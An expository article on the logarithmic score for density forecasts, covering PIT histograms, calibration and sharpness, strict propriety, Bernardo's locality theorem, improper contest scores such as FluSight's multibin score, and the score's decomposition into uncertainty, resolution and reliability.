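# The logarithmic score for density forecasts, and why imperfect recalibration can improve it

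## Density forecasts and how they are checked

A density forecast is a probability distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's noon temperature or next year's inflation rate. It states how probable every range of values is, rather than naming a single value. Meteorologists, central banks, financial risk managers and epidemiologists who follow influenza all issue density forecasts. The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, grades a density forecast by its density at the value that later occurs. Forecasters can also use past forecasts and outcomes to correct the next forecast. Statisticians call this recalibration, and it can raise the score even when the correction is somewhat wrong.

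### One outcome against a whole distribution

The cumulative distribution function F gives, for each value y, the probability that the quantity Y is at or below y. Its slope is the density f, so the area under f between two values is the probability that Y lands between them. Unlike a probability, a density has units (probability per degree, say), and it exceeds 1 wherever a lot of probability falls in a short interval.

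N(m, v) denotes the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose a forecaster issues N(18, 4) for tomorrow's noon temperature in degrees Celsius, a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the thermometer then reads 21. This reading alone can't show whether the forecast was right. If the forecast was exactly correct, readings of 21 or more would still occur about one day in fifteen, and a different forecast, N(20, 1), is also compatible with the reading. A single reading can refute a forecast only if the forecaster had ruled that value out as impossible.

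Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, point out that nobody observes the true density, even after the event, and that it may change from one period to the next. They still see a reason to aim for it, because every user can expect to do at least as well with the true density as with any other forecast. No ranking of wrong forecasts will satisfy every user, since users who weigh errors differently can disagree about which of two is better. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that a check has to pool many forecasts with their outcomes, because a single outcome does not reveal the distribution behind it.

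### The probability integral transform

Pooling results from different days requires a common scale, because Monday's forecast may be N(18, 4) and Tuesday's N(11, 1). The probability integral transform (PIT) provides that scale. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value, U = F(Y). Under the N(18, 4) forecast, the observed 21 degrees lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 93.3% of its probability below that point, so U = 0.933. A reading of 17 degrees would have given U = 0.309.

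If the forecast is the true distribution, U is uniform between 0 and 1. The proof takes one line. Let F be continuous and strictly increasing, and let Y really have distribution F. For any u between 0 and 1, U is at most u exactly when Y is at most F⁻¹(u), so

P(U ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the cumulative distribution of a uniform variable. The mean and width of the forecast drop out, and that is why PITs from very different days can go into one pool. Diebold and colleagues proved something further for forecasts made one period ahead: if every forecast matches the true density given the past, the PITs are also independent of one another.

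When the forecast is wrong, the same steps show how. Let the true distribution be G, with density g. Then P(U ≤ u) = G(F⁻¹(u)), and differentiating gives the density of U as

g(y) / f(y), taken at y = F⁻¹(u).

The ratio is above 1 where the forecaster gave too little density and below 1 where they gave too much. The PIT density, π, is the average of these ratios over a long run of forecasts (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*).

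### Reading the histogram

Forecasters plot the PITs in a histogram with bins of equal width. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. If the forecasts are correct, the bars are level apart from chance variation. If the forecasts are too wide, most outcomes fall near their middle, so the PITs pile up around one half and the histogram has a hump. If they are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails, so the PITs pile up near 0 and 1 and the histogram is U-shaped.

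A biased forecast tilts the PIT histogram. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 outcomes from N(0, 1) and compared them with the forecast N(0.5, 1), whose mean is half a unit too high. The PIT is below one half whenever the outcome is below 0.5, which happens 69% of the time, so the bars slope down from left to right.

Real forecasts often have several kinds of error at once. Diebold and colleagues simulated financial returns with fat tails and changing volatility, and used N(0, 1) as the forecast for 4,000 of them. The histogram had a bump in the middle and rose at both ends, because too many outcomes fell near the centre of the forecast and far out in its tails.

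Small samples also make the bars uneven. With 400 perfect forecasts and 20 bins, each bar holds 20 PITs on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a bar may well hold 12 or 28. This variation matters a good deal to anyone who uses the histogram to correct forecasts as well as check them.

### Ideal, calibrated and sharp

An ideal forecast is the true conditional distribution of Y given the information the forecaster used. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, define the term relative to an information set, so two forecasters who know different things can issue different densities that are both ideal.

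Probabilistic calibration is a weaker condition, requiring only that the PIT be uniform over the run of forecasts. Outcomes then exceed the stated 90% quantile one time in ten. Every interval between two stated quantiles also contains the outcome as often as its nominal probability (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026, *Hierarchies of Calibration*). Ideal forecasts always meet this condition, because U is uniform given the forecaster's information, as proved above, and an average of uniform distributions is uniform.

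Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast densities are, and it does not depend on the outcomes. A common measure is the width of the central 90% interval. Gneiting and colleagues state the forecaster's goal as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, because a narrow forecast is useful only if its probabilities match how often events occur.

A simple artificial example, adapted from theirs, separates these properties. Each day, μ is drawn from N(0, 1), and the outcome Y is then drawn from N(μ, 1). Here μ represents the current state of the atmosphere, which a forecaster may or may not look at. Four forecasters predict Y.

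| Forecaster | Forecast | Width of 90% interval | Outcomes inside it | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 3.29 | 90% | flat |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 4.65 | 90% | flat |
| Informed but too wide | N(μ, 2) | 4.65 | 98% | hump |
| Informed but too narrow | N(μ, 0.25) | 1.64 | 59% | U |

The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of Y every day. Since Y is μ plus independent noise, each with variance 1, that distribution is N(0, 2). This forecast is ideal relative to no information, so it is calibrated. On a day with μ = 1 its PIT is far from uniform, because 84% of outcomes exceed the forecast median of 0. On a day with μ = −1, 84% fall below the median, and over all days these departures from uniformity cancel.

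The forecasters who know μ but misjudge the spread belong to a family that Gneiting and Ranjan analyse, N(μ, σ²), with a U for σ below 1 and a hump for σ above 1. The ratio g/f gives the exact shape. With q for the standard normal quantile at u, the PIT density is

π(u) = σ exp(−(σ² − 1) q² / 2).

For variance 2 this is √2 exp(−q²/2), which peaks at 1.41 in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. For variance 0.25 it is ½ exp(3q²/8), which is 0.5 in the middle and grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

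### What a flat histogram can hide

The PIT histogram does not distinguish the table's ideal forecaster from its climatological one. These two differ only in the information behind their forecasts. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) says the same of calibrated forecasts of different sharpness in general, but this does not always hold. In a counterexample from Gneiting and Ranjan, a forecaster who knows μ flips a coin and, depending on the result, issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) with either N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1). The PITs are exactly uniform, but the forecast is not ideal for any information set.

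Pooled PITs can look uniform even when every forecast is wrong. In an example that Gneiting and colleagues adapt from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, a head forecaster assigns each day's task at random to one of three students. The students issue N(μ + 0.5, 1), N(μ − 0.5, 1) and N(μ, 1.69). Their errors offset one another so closely that the cumulative distribution of the pooled PITs stays within about 0.003 of uniform, and a histogram of 10,000 PITs looks flat.

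In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill also warns against reading every U-shaped histogram as a sign of too little spread. If a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between N(μ + 1, 1) and N(μ − 1, 1), the variance is right every time, but the histogram is still U-shaped because the outcome often lands in one tail or the other. Hamill wrote about the rank histogram, the version for ensembles (sets of simulation runs that stand in for a density), which counts where the outcome ranks among the runs. According to Dirkson and Buehner, researchers and weather centres still treat a flat rank histogram as proof that the spread is right, and tuning an ensemble towards flatness can make its forecasts worse.

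Additional checks catch some of this. In the simulated returns of Diebold and colleagues, a forecaster who issued the same long-run distribution every day got an almost perfectly flat histogram. But the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean were correlated from one day to the next, a clear sign that the forecasts missed the swings in volatility. Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration, the strongest standard that refers only to forecasts and outcomes. It requires that, among all occasions with a given forecast, the outcomes follow exactly that forecast. They consider this very difficult, if not impossible, to check for continuous quantities, so in practice everyone uses a weaker standard.

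### Entropy, divergence and units

Interval width is one measure of sharpness, and entropy is another. The entropy of a density p is

H(p) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy,

with the natural logarithm. It is low when the density is concentrated. A uniform density on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative if w is below 1, and doubling the standard deviation of a normal density adds log 2, or 0.693.

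Measures of sharpness can disagree. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives an example in which the outcome is uniform on [0, 1] on each of two occasions. In one version, the forecaster first spreads half the probability evenly over the first third of the interval and half evenly over the rest, then issues the mirror image on the second occasion. Over the pair, the PIT is exactly uniform. The forecaster is less sharp than the true distribution by variance (an average of 0.0856 against 0.0833) but sharper by entropy (−0.059 against 0). So a calibrated forecast can look sharper than the true distribution, and if calibration means only a uniform PIT, "as sharp as possible subject to calibration" does not identify the ideal forecast.

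The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one density q is from another density p:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) dy.

It is never negative. The proof rests on the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q/p and integrate over the values where p is positive:

−KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(q/p) ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) = ∫ q − ∫ p ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

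The divergence is zero only when q = p wherever p is positive, apart from sets of probability zero. It also depends on the order of the arguments. KL(p‖q) is 0.32 when p is N(0, 1) and q is N(0, 4), but 0.81 if we swap the two densities.

If p is the PIT density π and q is the uniform density, which equals 1, the formula reduces to ∫ π log π, the negative of the entropy of π. Hence no density on [0, 1] has positive entropy, and Rumack and colleagues use the negative entropy of the PIT as a measure of miscalibration, which is zero when the PIT density is flat and larger the further it is from flat. Wu and Griffin (2026) explain in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that the KL divergence of a forecast from the true density equals the divergence of its PIT density from uniform, because passing from Y to U = F(Y) only relabels the outcomes, which leaves the divergence unchanged.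 This equality holds for a single forecast, given the information that fixes the true density, but fails for PITs pooled over many days, as the climatological forecaster shows.

The log score of a density forecast is log f(y), the natural logarithm of its density at the observed value. It is measured in nats, and higher is better. Ignorance is −log₂ f(y), measured in bits, so lower is better. One bit is 0.693 nats. The noon forecast N(18, 4) had density 0.065 per degree at 21 degrees, so its log score was −2.74 nats and its ignorance was 3.95 bits. Authors differ on the sign and the name. Wu and Griffin, like Rumack and colleagues, count a higher score as better. Gneiting and colleagues include the minus sign in the logarithmic score and treat it as a penalty. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen call −log f(y) ignorance without specifying the base.

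## The logarithmic score: definition, strict propriety and locality

In 2002 Roulston and Smith used the name "ignorance" for −log₂ f(y), the negative of Good's score in base 2. Forecasters usually average the score over many forecasts.

If each forecast is a density for the next outcome given the earlier ones, the product of the densities at the observed values is the joint density that the forecaster gave to the whole record. The sum of the log scores is the logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, which statisticians use to compare models. According to Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, no other score is consistent with that use.

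For events with a list of possible outcomes, the score uses probabilities instead of densities, and ignorance is measured in bits. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains this with a guessing game. One player picks a number from 1 to 1024, and the other asks yes-or-no questions that split the remaining numbers in half. Each answer doubles the probability of the right number, so ten questions are enough, and a forecast of 1/1024 for every number has an ignorance of 10 bits. A forecast that gives rain a probability of one quarter has an ignorance of 2 bits if it rains and 0.415 bits if it stays dry. The public forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities (*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025)).

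### Strict propriety

A score is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. To check this for the log score, let Y have density g and let the forecaster issue f. The expected score is ∫ g log f, and it falls short of what the true density would have earned by

∫ g log g − ∫ g log f = ∫ g log(g/f) = KL(g‖f).

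We proved in the previous section that this divergence is never negative and is zero only if f and g agree. The log score is therefore strictly proper, and a wrong forecast's expected score is worse than that of the true density by the forecast's KL divergence from the truth.

The two noon forecasts from the previous section show how far one day's result can differ from the expected result. At 21 degrees, N(20, 1) scores −1.42 and N(18, 4) scores −2.74, a difference of 1.32 nats in favour of N(20, 1). But if the temperature followed N(18, 4), N(20, 1) would score 2.81 nats lower than N(18, 4) on average, because readings of 16 or 17 degrees would be common and its density there is tiny. If the temperature followed N(20, 1), N(18, 4) would score 0.82 nats lower than N(20, 1) on average.

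The same calculation applies when the true density is unknown. If g is the density the forecaster believes, she expects her best score from reporting g. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, uses the standard term hedging for issuing a different forecast because it has a better expected score. Du points out that propriety matters even when no one is reporting a belief, since modellers also use scores to choose parameters. An improper score would lead them to choose the wrong ones.

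The proof requires that both distributions have densities and that ∫ g log g is finite. The expected score of f is then either finite or −∞. It is −∞ if, for example, f is zero over a range where Y falls with positive probability.

Daily rainfall has no density in this sense, because a total of exactly zero has positive probability. A forecaster could exploit this to get an arbitrarily high score on dry days. If she spreads a tenth of her probability evenly between 0 and w millimetres, her density there is at least 0.1/w, so she scores at least log(0.1/w) on every dry day, which grows without limit as w shrinks. Scoring dry days by the forecast probability of zero and wet days by the density prevents this.

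### Units and changes of variable

A density can exceed 1, so the log score of a continuous quantity can be positive. The score's level also depends on the units of Y, because the density is measured per unit of Y.

Suppose two forecasters predict the level of a river, and the gauge then reads 2.1 metres. Forecaster A issued N(2, 0.01) in metres, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Forecaster B issued N(2.1, 0.04), with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres.

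| | Density per metre | Score in metres | Density per centimetre | Score in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.0242 | −3.72 |
| B | 1.99 | 0.69 | 0.0199 | −3.91 |
| A minus B | | 0.19 | | 0.19 |

Switching to centimetres divides both densities by 100 and so takes log 100, or 4.61, off both scores. A's lead stays at 0.19 nats.

The same holds for any smooth change of variable. Let Z = t(Y), where t is smooth and always increasing or always decreasing, with a slope that is never zero. The density of Z is f(y)/|t′(y)|, so the log score changes by −log|t′(y)|. This term depends on the outcome but not on the forecast, so it cancels when we subtract one forecaster's score from another's. For example, converting two epidemiologists' forecasts of a case count into forecasts of its logarithm leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. Du shows that several other strictly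 proper scores lack this property and can rank two forecasts differently after such a change.

A log score of 0.88 therefore means little on its own, and a score of zero does not separate good forecasts from bad ones. Graziani and colleagues define ignorance as −log₂(f(y)/c(y)), where c is the long-run distribution of Y. This version has no units, and its average is negative if the forecasts beat the long-run distribution.

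Rounding connects the continuous score to the discrete one. If a thermometer reads to the nearest tenth of a degree, the forecast N(18, 4) gives the reading 21.0 a probability of about 0.065 × 0.1, or 0.0065, which is an ignorance of 7.3 bits. The density contributes 3.95 of these bits, and rounding to a tenth of a degree adds the same 3.3 bits to every forecaster's score.

### Locality and Bernardo's theorem

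There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and proper ones are easy to construct. *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2011) describes a general method that starts with any decision whose loss depends on the action and the outcome. The score is the loss from the action that has the lowest expected loss under the forecast. Acting on the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss, so the score is always proper.

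Locality narrows the choice. A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through its density at the value that occurred. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that if a score is local, strictly proper and smooth in the density, it must have the form

A log f(y) + B(y).

Here A is a constant, positive if higher scores are better, and B(y) depends only on the outcome. That term cancels in any comparison between forecasters, as the change of units did, so the log score is essentially the only score that meets all three conditions.

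A case with three outcomes shows why. Let s(q) be the score when the forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected score is p₁s(q₁) + p₂s(q₂) + p₃s(q₃). Honest reporting can be best only if shifting a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain, which requires

p₁ s′(p₁) = p₂ s′(p₂) = p₃ s′(p₃).

Since this must hold for all true probabilities, p s′(p) must equal a constant A, so s′(p) = A/p and s(p) is A log p plus a constant. McCutcheon credits this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and proves it without assuming that s has a derivative.

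The theorem requires more than two possible outcomes, as Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014) note in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*. With two outcomes, the condition only requires p s′(p) to have the same value at p and 1 − p, and other scores satisfy it too. For example, the Brier score, written as s(q) = −(1 − q)², gives p s′(p) = 2p(1 − p), which is the same for p and 1 − p.

For a density, the same balance requires that the true density g, multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to f at f = g, be the same for every y. Integrating that slope with respect to f gives the logarithm again, plus a term that can vary with y.

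An online essay on Bernardo's theorem, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls locality a reasonable premise but harder to motivate than propriety. McCutcheon defends it with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. For tails followed by a six, Amy says 0.1 and Beatrice 0.15, which leaves 0.2 and 0.15 respectively for tails followed by any other number. The coin lands heads. Amy's squared errors sum to 0.14 and Beatrice's to 0.135, so the Brier score puts Beatrice ahead, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Under the log score they tie, because both gave heads the same probability.

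The philosopher James Joyce defended a condition that conflicts with locality. He argued that if two different forecasts are equally accurate for a given outcome, their midpoint should count as more accurate than either. Part of his case was that randomly nudging a person's probabilities is as likely to move her away from the truth as towards it, and so should count as harmful. McCutcheon agrees when the nudge changes the probability of the outcome that happened, but sees no harm when it only moves probability between outcomes that did not happen. Joyce later treated the condition as optional.

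Parry and colleagues relax locality by letting the score also use derivatives of the density at the outcome. They find new proper scores when the highest derivative is of even order, and none when it is odd. Hyvärinen proposed the simplest in 2005:

f″(y)/f(y) − ½ (f′(y)/f(y))²,

where lower is better. For the forecast N(m, v) this equals (y − m)²/(2v²) − 1/v. If m is the true mean and v₀ the true variance, the expected value is v₀/(2v²) − 1/v, which is lowest at v = v₀, as propriety requires. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011), the companion paper by Ehm and Gneiting, fully characterizes the scores that use derivatives up to the second.

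Multiplying f by a constant changes neither Hyvärinen's score nor any of the new scores that Parry and colleagues construct, so modellers can use these scores when they know a density only up to a constant that is hard to compute. But the scores reflect the shape of the density near the outcome rather than its height. If a forecast has two narrow peaks far apart, moving probability from one to the other hardly changes these scores, although it does change the log score.

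### Scores that reward misreporting

The linear score, f(y) without the logarithm, is local, so by Bernardo's theorem it can't be strictly proper. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives its yes-or-no version as a cautionary example. Suppose a health official believes that an outbreak has probability 0.6 and reports p. Her expected score is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. She maximizes it by reporting p = 1, which gives 0.60, rather than her actual belief, which gives 0.52.

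For densities, the linear score f(y) gives forecasters an incentive to concentrate all the probability at the peak of the true density g. If Y follows N(0, 1), forecasting N(0, 1) has an expected linear score of 0.282, but forecasting N(0, σ²) with a smaller σ scores higher, approaching 0.399 as σ shrinks to zero. Doubling the linear score and subtracting ∫f² makes it strictly proper, because 2f(y) − ∫f² has expected value ∫g² − ∫(f − g)², which is highest when f = g. The new score is no longer local, because ∫f² depends on the whole forecast.

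A US influenza contest used a less obvious improper score for several years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the contest, now called FluSight, since 2013. Teams divide their probability among bins, such as the weeks in which the season might peak. For 2015–16 the score was

ln(p(i−1) + p(i) + p(i+1)),

where i is the bin that turned out to be right. Counting the neighbouring bins was meant to reduce the effect of later revisions to the surveillance data, according to McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. Later contests counted five bins on each side for the level of flu-like illness, with bins 0.1 percentage points wide. There is an understandable motive for this, because the log score gives no credit for a near miss.

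Bracher shows that a forecaster can raise her expected score by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose she believes that the peak will fall in week 3, 4 or 5, each with probability one third. If she reports this, she scores ln 1 = 0 when the peak comes in week 4. When it comes in week 3 or 5, only two of her three bins count, and she scores ln(2/3) = −0.405. Her expected score is therefore −0.270. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, all her probability counts in any of the three weeks, so her expected score is 0. The table adds three more of Bracher's cases, with probabilities for weeks 2 to 6 in order.

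| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the third row, the best report gives no probability to week 4, which the forecaster thinks is most likely. In the last row, she thinks week 2 is most likely but reports near-certainty about week 3.

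This happens because the contest score equals the log score of a blurred forecast, plus ln 3. The blurred forecast replaces each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its two neighbours. Since the log score is strictly proper, the forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match her belief, so she submits a forecast sharper than her belief. In the second row, blurring the best report reproduces her belief exactly.

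Bracher tried this on real forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. Adjusting them raised the average score on all seven targets. For flu levels one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19. But the adjusted forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher thought them unlikely to be useful to health officials. He strongly doubted that any team had deliberately manipulated the score, but warned that tuning a model to the contest score could have the same effect by accident.

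In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza*, a group of participating teams accepted the criticism and said that they had not altered their forecasts to exploit the score. Most of their individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but their combined forecasts were tuned to the contest's version. From the 2019–20 season, the contest counted only the probability assigned to the correct bin (*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*). *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes this change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it.

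The contest also replaced any score below −10 with −10, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that this alone makes a log score improper. An outcome given a probability below about 0.000045 gets the same score as one given probability zero, so a forecaster can move that probability to another bin and slightly raise the expected score. This flaw is much smaller in practice than the one Bracher found.

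### What a difference in score is worth in bets

A difference in log score also has a meaning in money, which Graziani and colleagues trace to John Kelly's analysis of horse races. A bookmaker gives horse i the probability gᵢ and sets fair odds, so a winning stake returns 1/gᵢ times its value. A bettor with probabilities hᵢ divides all his money among the horses in those proportions. If horse i wins, his wealth is multiplied by

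hᵢ / gᵢ.

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the bookmaker's ignorance minus the bettor's. These logarithms add from race to race, so after n races the bettor's wealth has grown by a factor of 2 to the power nΔ, where Δ is the average difference in bits. Dividing his money in proportion to his probabilities is also his best plan for long-run growth, because strict propriety means that any other division has a lower expected logarithm under his own beliefs.

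Suppose the bookmaker gives each of three horses a probability of 1/3, and the bettor correctly gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Half the time the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and otherwise by 0.75. The average factor is 1.125, but growth over many races depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is 0.085 bits, or growth by a factor of 1.06 per race.

If the odds are fair and the bettor reinvests everything, an advantage of 0.2 bits multiplies his wealth by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, per round. That is a factor of 4 in ten rounds and about 1,000 in fifty. A bookmaker who kept 13% of every payout would cancel the advantage. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets the difference between two methods' average log scores in the same way, as the winnings from betting on one method's forecasts at prices set by the other's.

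Kelly's race has a finite list of horses, so it does not apply directly to a continuous quantity. One way round this is to bet on which percentile range of a forecast will contain the outcome. Graziani and colleagues prefer what they call the entropy game. Two players each issue a density, f₁ and f₂, and observe y. They then compute

w = log₂( f₁(y) / f₂(y) ).

If w is positive, the player who issued f₂ pays w to the other player. If w is negative, the player who issued f₁ pays |w|. The units of Y cancel in the ratio. At 21 degrees, the player with N(18, 4) would pay 1.90 to the player with N(20, 1).

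The expected payment per round is the difference between the two players' expected ignorance, so the player whose forecasts are closer to the true distribution in average KL divergence wins in the long run. Winnings add up in this game instead of multiplying as they do in Kelly's horse race, and Graziani and colleagues describe it as the logarithm of the horse race. They use it to test recalibration by having one player issue the original forecast and the other the recalibrated one.

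## How one score rewards both calibration and sharpness

In the first section, the climatological forecaster is calibrated but ignores μ, and another forecaster uses μ but states too wide a spread. The log score measures both faults in the same unit. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes proper scores as assessing calibration and sharpness simultaneously, and a short calculation shows how the log score does this.

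### Splitting the expected score

Let Q, with density q, be the true distribution of Y given the forecast F. It describes the outcomes across all occasions when the forecaster issues F. If Q equals F for every forecast, the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

When the forecaster issues f, the outcome has density q. As in the proof of strict propriety, her expected negative log score exceeds the entropy of Q by a KL divergence:

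−∫ q log f = H(Q) + KL(Q‖F).

Averaging over all her forecasts gives

E[−log f(Y)] = E[H(Q)] + E[KL(Q‖F)].

The first term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once someone has read the forecast. To find how much the forecast removed, compare Q with C, the long-run distribution of Y, whose density is c. The average of q over all forecasts is c, so

E[KL(Q‖C)] = E[∫ q log q] − E[∫ q log c] = −E[H(Q)] − ∫ c log c = H(Y) − E[H(Q)],

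where H(Y) is the entropy of c. This quantity is the information that the forecast carries about Y, also known as mutual information. Substituting for E[H(Q)] gives

E[−log f(Y)] = H(Y) − E[KL(Q‖C)] + E[KL(Q‖F)].

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls these terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty is the same for every forecaster and equals the expected score of someone who always issues the long-run distribution. Resolution is high if the outcomes follow very different distributions after different forecasts. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty that is zero for auto-calibrated forecasts and grows as the stated probabilities move away from the true ones. A change in the units of Y alters only the uncertainty term.

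Bröcker derived the split for every strictly proper score, each with its own entropy and divergence, but only for quantities with finitely many outcomes. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, notes that the split extends to continuous distributions. For the log score, the steps above need only densities and finite entropies.

### The four forecasters' scores

The long-run distribution of Y is N(0, 2), so the uncertainty is 1.766 nats for all four forecasters. Three of them centre their forecasts on μ, so a reader can infer μ from the forecast. Q is therefore N(μ, 1), with entropy 1.419, and the resolution is 0.347. The climatological forecaster issues the same density, C, every day, so Q and F both equal C, and her resolution and reliability terms are zero. For a forecast N(μ, σ²), the reliability term is ½(log σ² + 1/σ² − 1).

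| Forecaster | Forecast | Resolution | Reliability | Expected log score | Entropy of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 0.347 | 0 | −1.419 | 1.419 |
| Informed but too wide | N(μ, 2) | 0.347 | 0.097 | −1.516 | 1.766 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | −1.766 | 1.766 |
| Informed but too narrow | N(μ, 0.25) | 0.347 | 0.807 | −2.226 | 0.726 |

An informed but miscalibrated forecast can therefore score better than a calibrated one. The too-wide forecaster has a humped PIT histogram and the climatological forecaster has a flat one, but the too-wide forecaster scores better by 0.25 nats per outcome. She gains more than three times as much from knowing μ as she loses by overstating the spread.

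A sharp but miscalibrated forecast can score worse than a calibrated but less sharp one. The too-narrow forecaster issues the sharpest densities of the four but has the worst score, 0.46 nats behind the climatological forecaster, who ignores μ. Overconfidence is penalized more heavily than underconfidence here. Stating half the true standard deviation worsens the score by 0.807 nats, while stating double worsens it by 0.318. A forecaster who knows μ scores better than the climatological forecaster as long as her stated standard deviation is between about 0.61 and 2.08 (the correct value is 1).

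### Resolution is not sharpness

Sharpness depends only on the forecast densities, while resolution depends on how the distribution of outcomes varies from one forecast to another. The too-wide and climatological forecasts are equally sharp, with an entropy of 1.766, but only the too-wide forecast has any resolution. The three informed forecasters have the same resolution but very different sharpness.

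Writers often use one name for both resolution and sharpness. Bröcker mentions "sharpness term" as another name for resolution, and *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) writes "resolution (or sharpness)". This is harmless for auto-calibrated forecasts, because Q then equals F and resolution is H(Y) minus the average entropy of the forecasts, so both measures rank forecasters the same way. For miscalibrated forecasts the two can differ widely, as the table shows.

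*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* gives a split that does include sharpness. It writes the expected negative log score as the forecast's entropy plus a remainder, which it calls calibration. This gives 0.726 + 1.5 for the too-narrow forecaster and 1.766 − 0.25 for the too-wide one. The second remainder is negative because outcomes fall closer to the centre than the forecast implies. A miscalibrated forecast can therefore have a lower remainder than a perfect one, whose remainder is zero, so the remainder does not penalize miscalibration the way the reliability term does.

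A forecast may also leave out information that the forecaster has. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates the resulting loss from the loss due to miscalibration, again for finite lists of outcomes. In the paper's example, an event has probability 0.9 in one situation and 0.1 in another, and the two situations are equally common. A forecaster who always says one half is perfectly calibrated, but on average she scores 0.368 nats worse than someone who gives the correct probability in each situation. Recalibrating her forecasts can't recover that loss, because she gives the same number in both situations.

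Miscalibration, by contrast, can be corrected, because someone who knew Q could issue it instead of F. Bröcker proves that no forecast computed from F has a better expected score than Q. The reliability term is therefore the most that correcting the forecasts can gain without new information, although a single calibration model applied to every forecast may remove only part of it.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

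Unlike the log score, Gneiting and colleagues' goal of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration counts sharpness only once a forecaster is calibrated. They conjectured that pursuing this goal is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast, and they deliberately stated this "sharpness principle" loosely. On one reading, any forecast that meets a sufficiently strict form of calibration is ideal. On a weaker reading, a sufficiently calibrated forecast is at least as spread out as the ideal one.

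The principle fails when calibration means only a uniform PIT, as the two-part forecast in the first section showed, but it holds for auto-calibration. Tsyplakov's proof uses the fact that an auto-calibrated forecast has a reliability term of zero, so its expected log score is minus its average entropy. The ideal forecast is auto-calibrated and has the highest expected score of all forecasts that use the same information, so it has the lowest average entropy of the auto-calibrated ones.

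Gneiting and colleagues motivated the principle with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes in which four forecasters all had nearly flat PIT histograms. The ideal forecaster had the best average log score (−1.41), followed by Hamill's head forecaster with three students (−1.52), the coin-flipping forecaster who mixes in a shifted density (−1.53) and the climatological forecaster (−1.75). Their 90% intervals widened in the same order, with widths of 3.29, 3.62, 3.68 and 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that comparisons of forecasters should routinely assess sharpness, through interval widths and proper scores.

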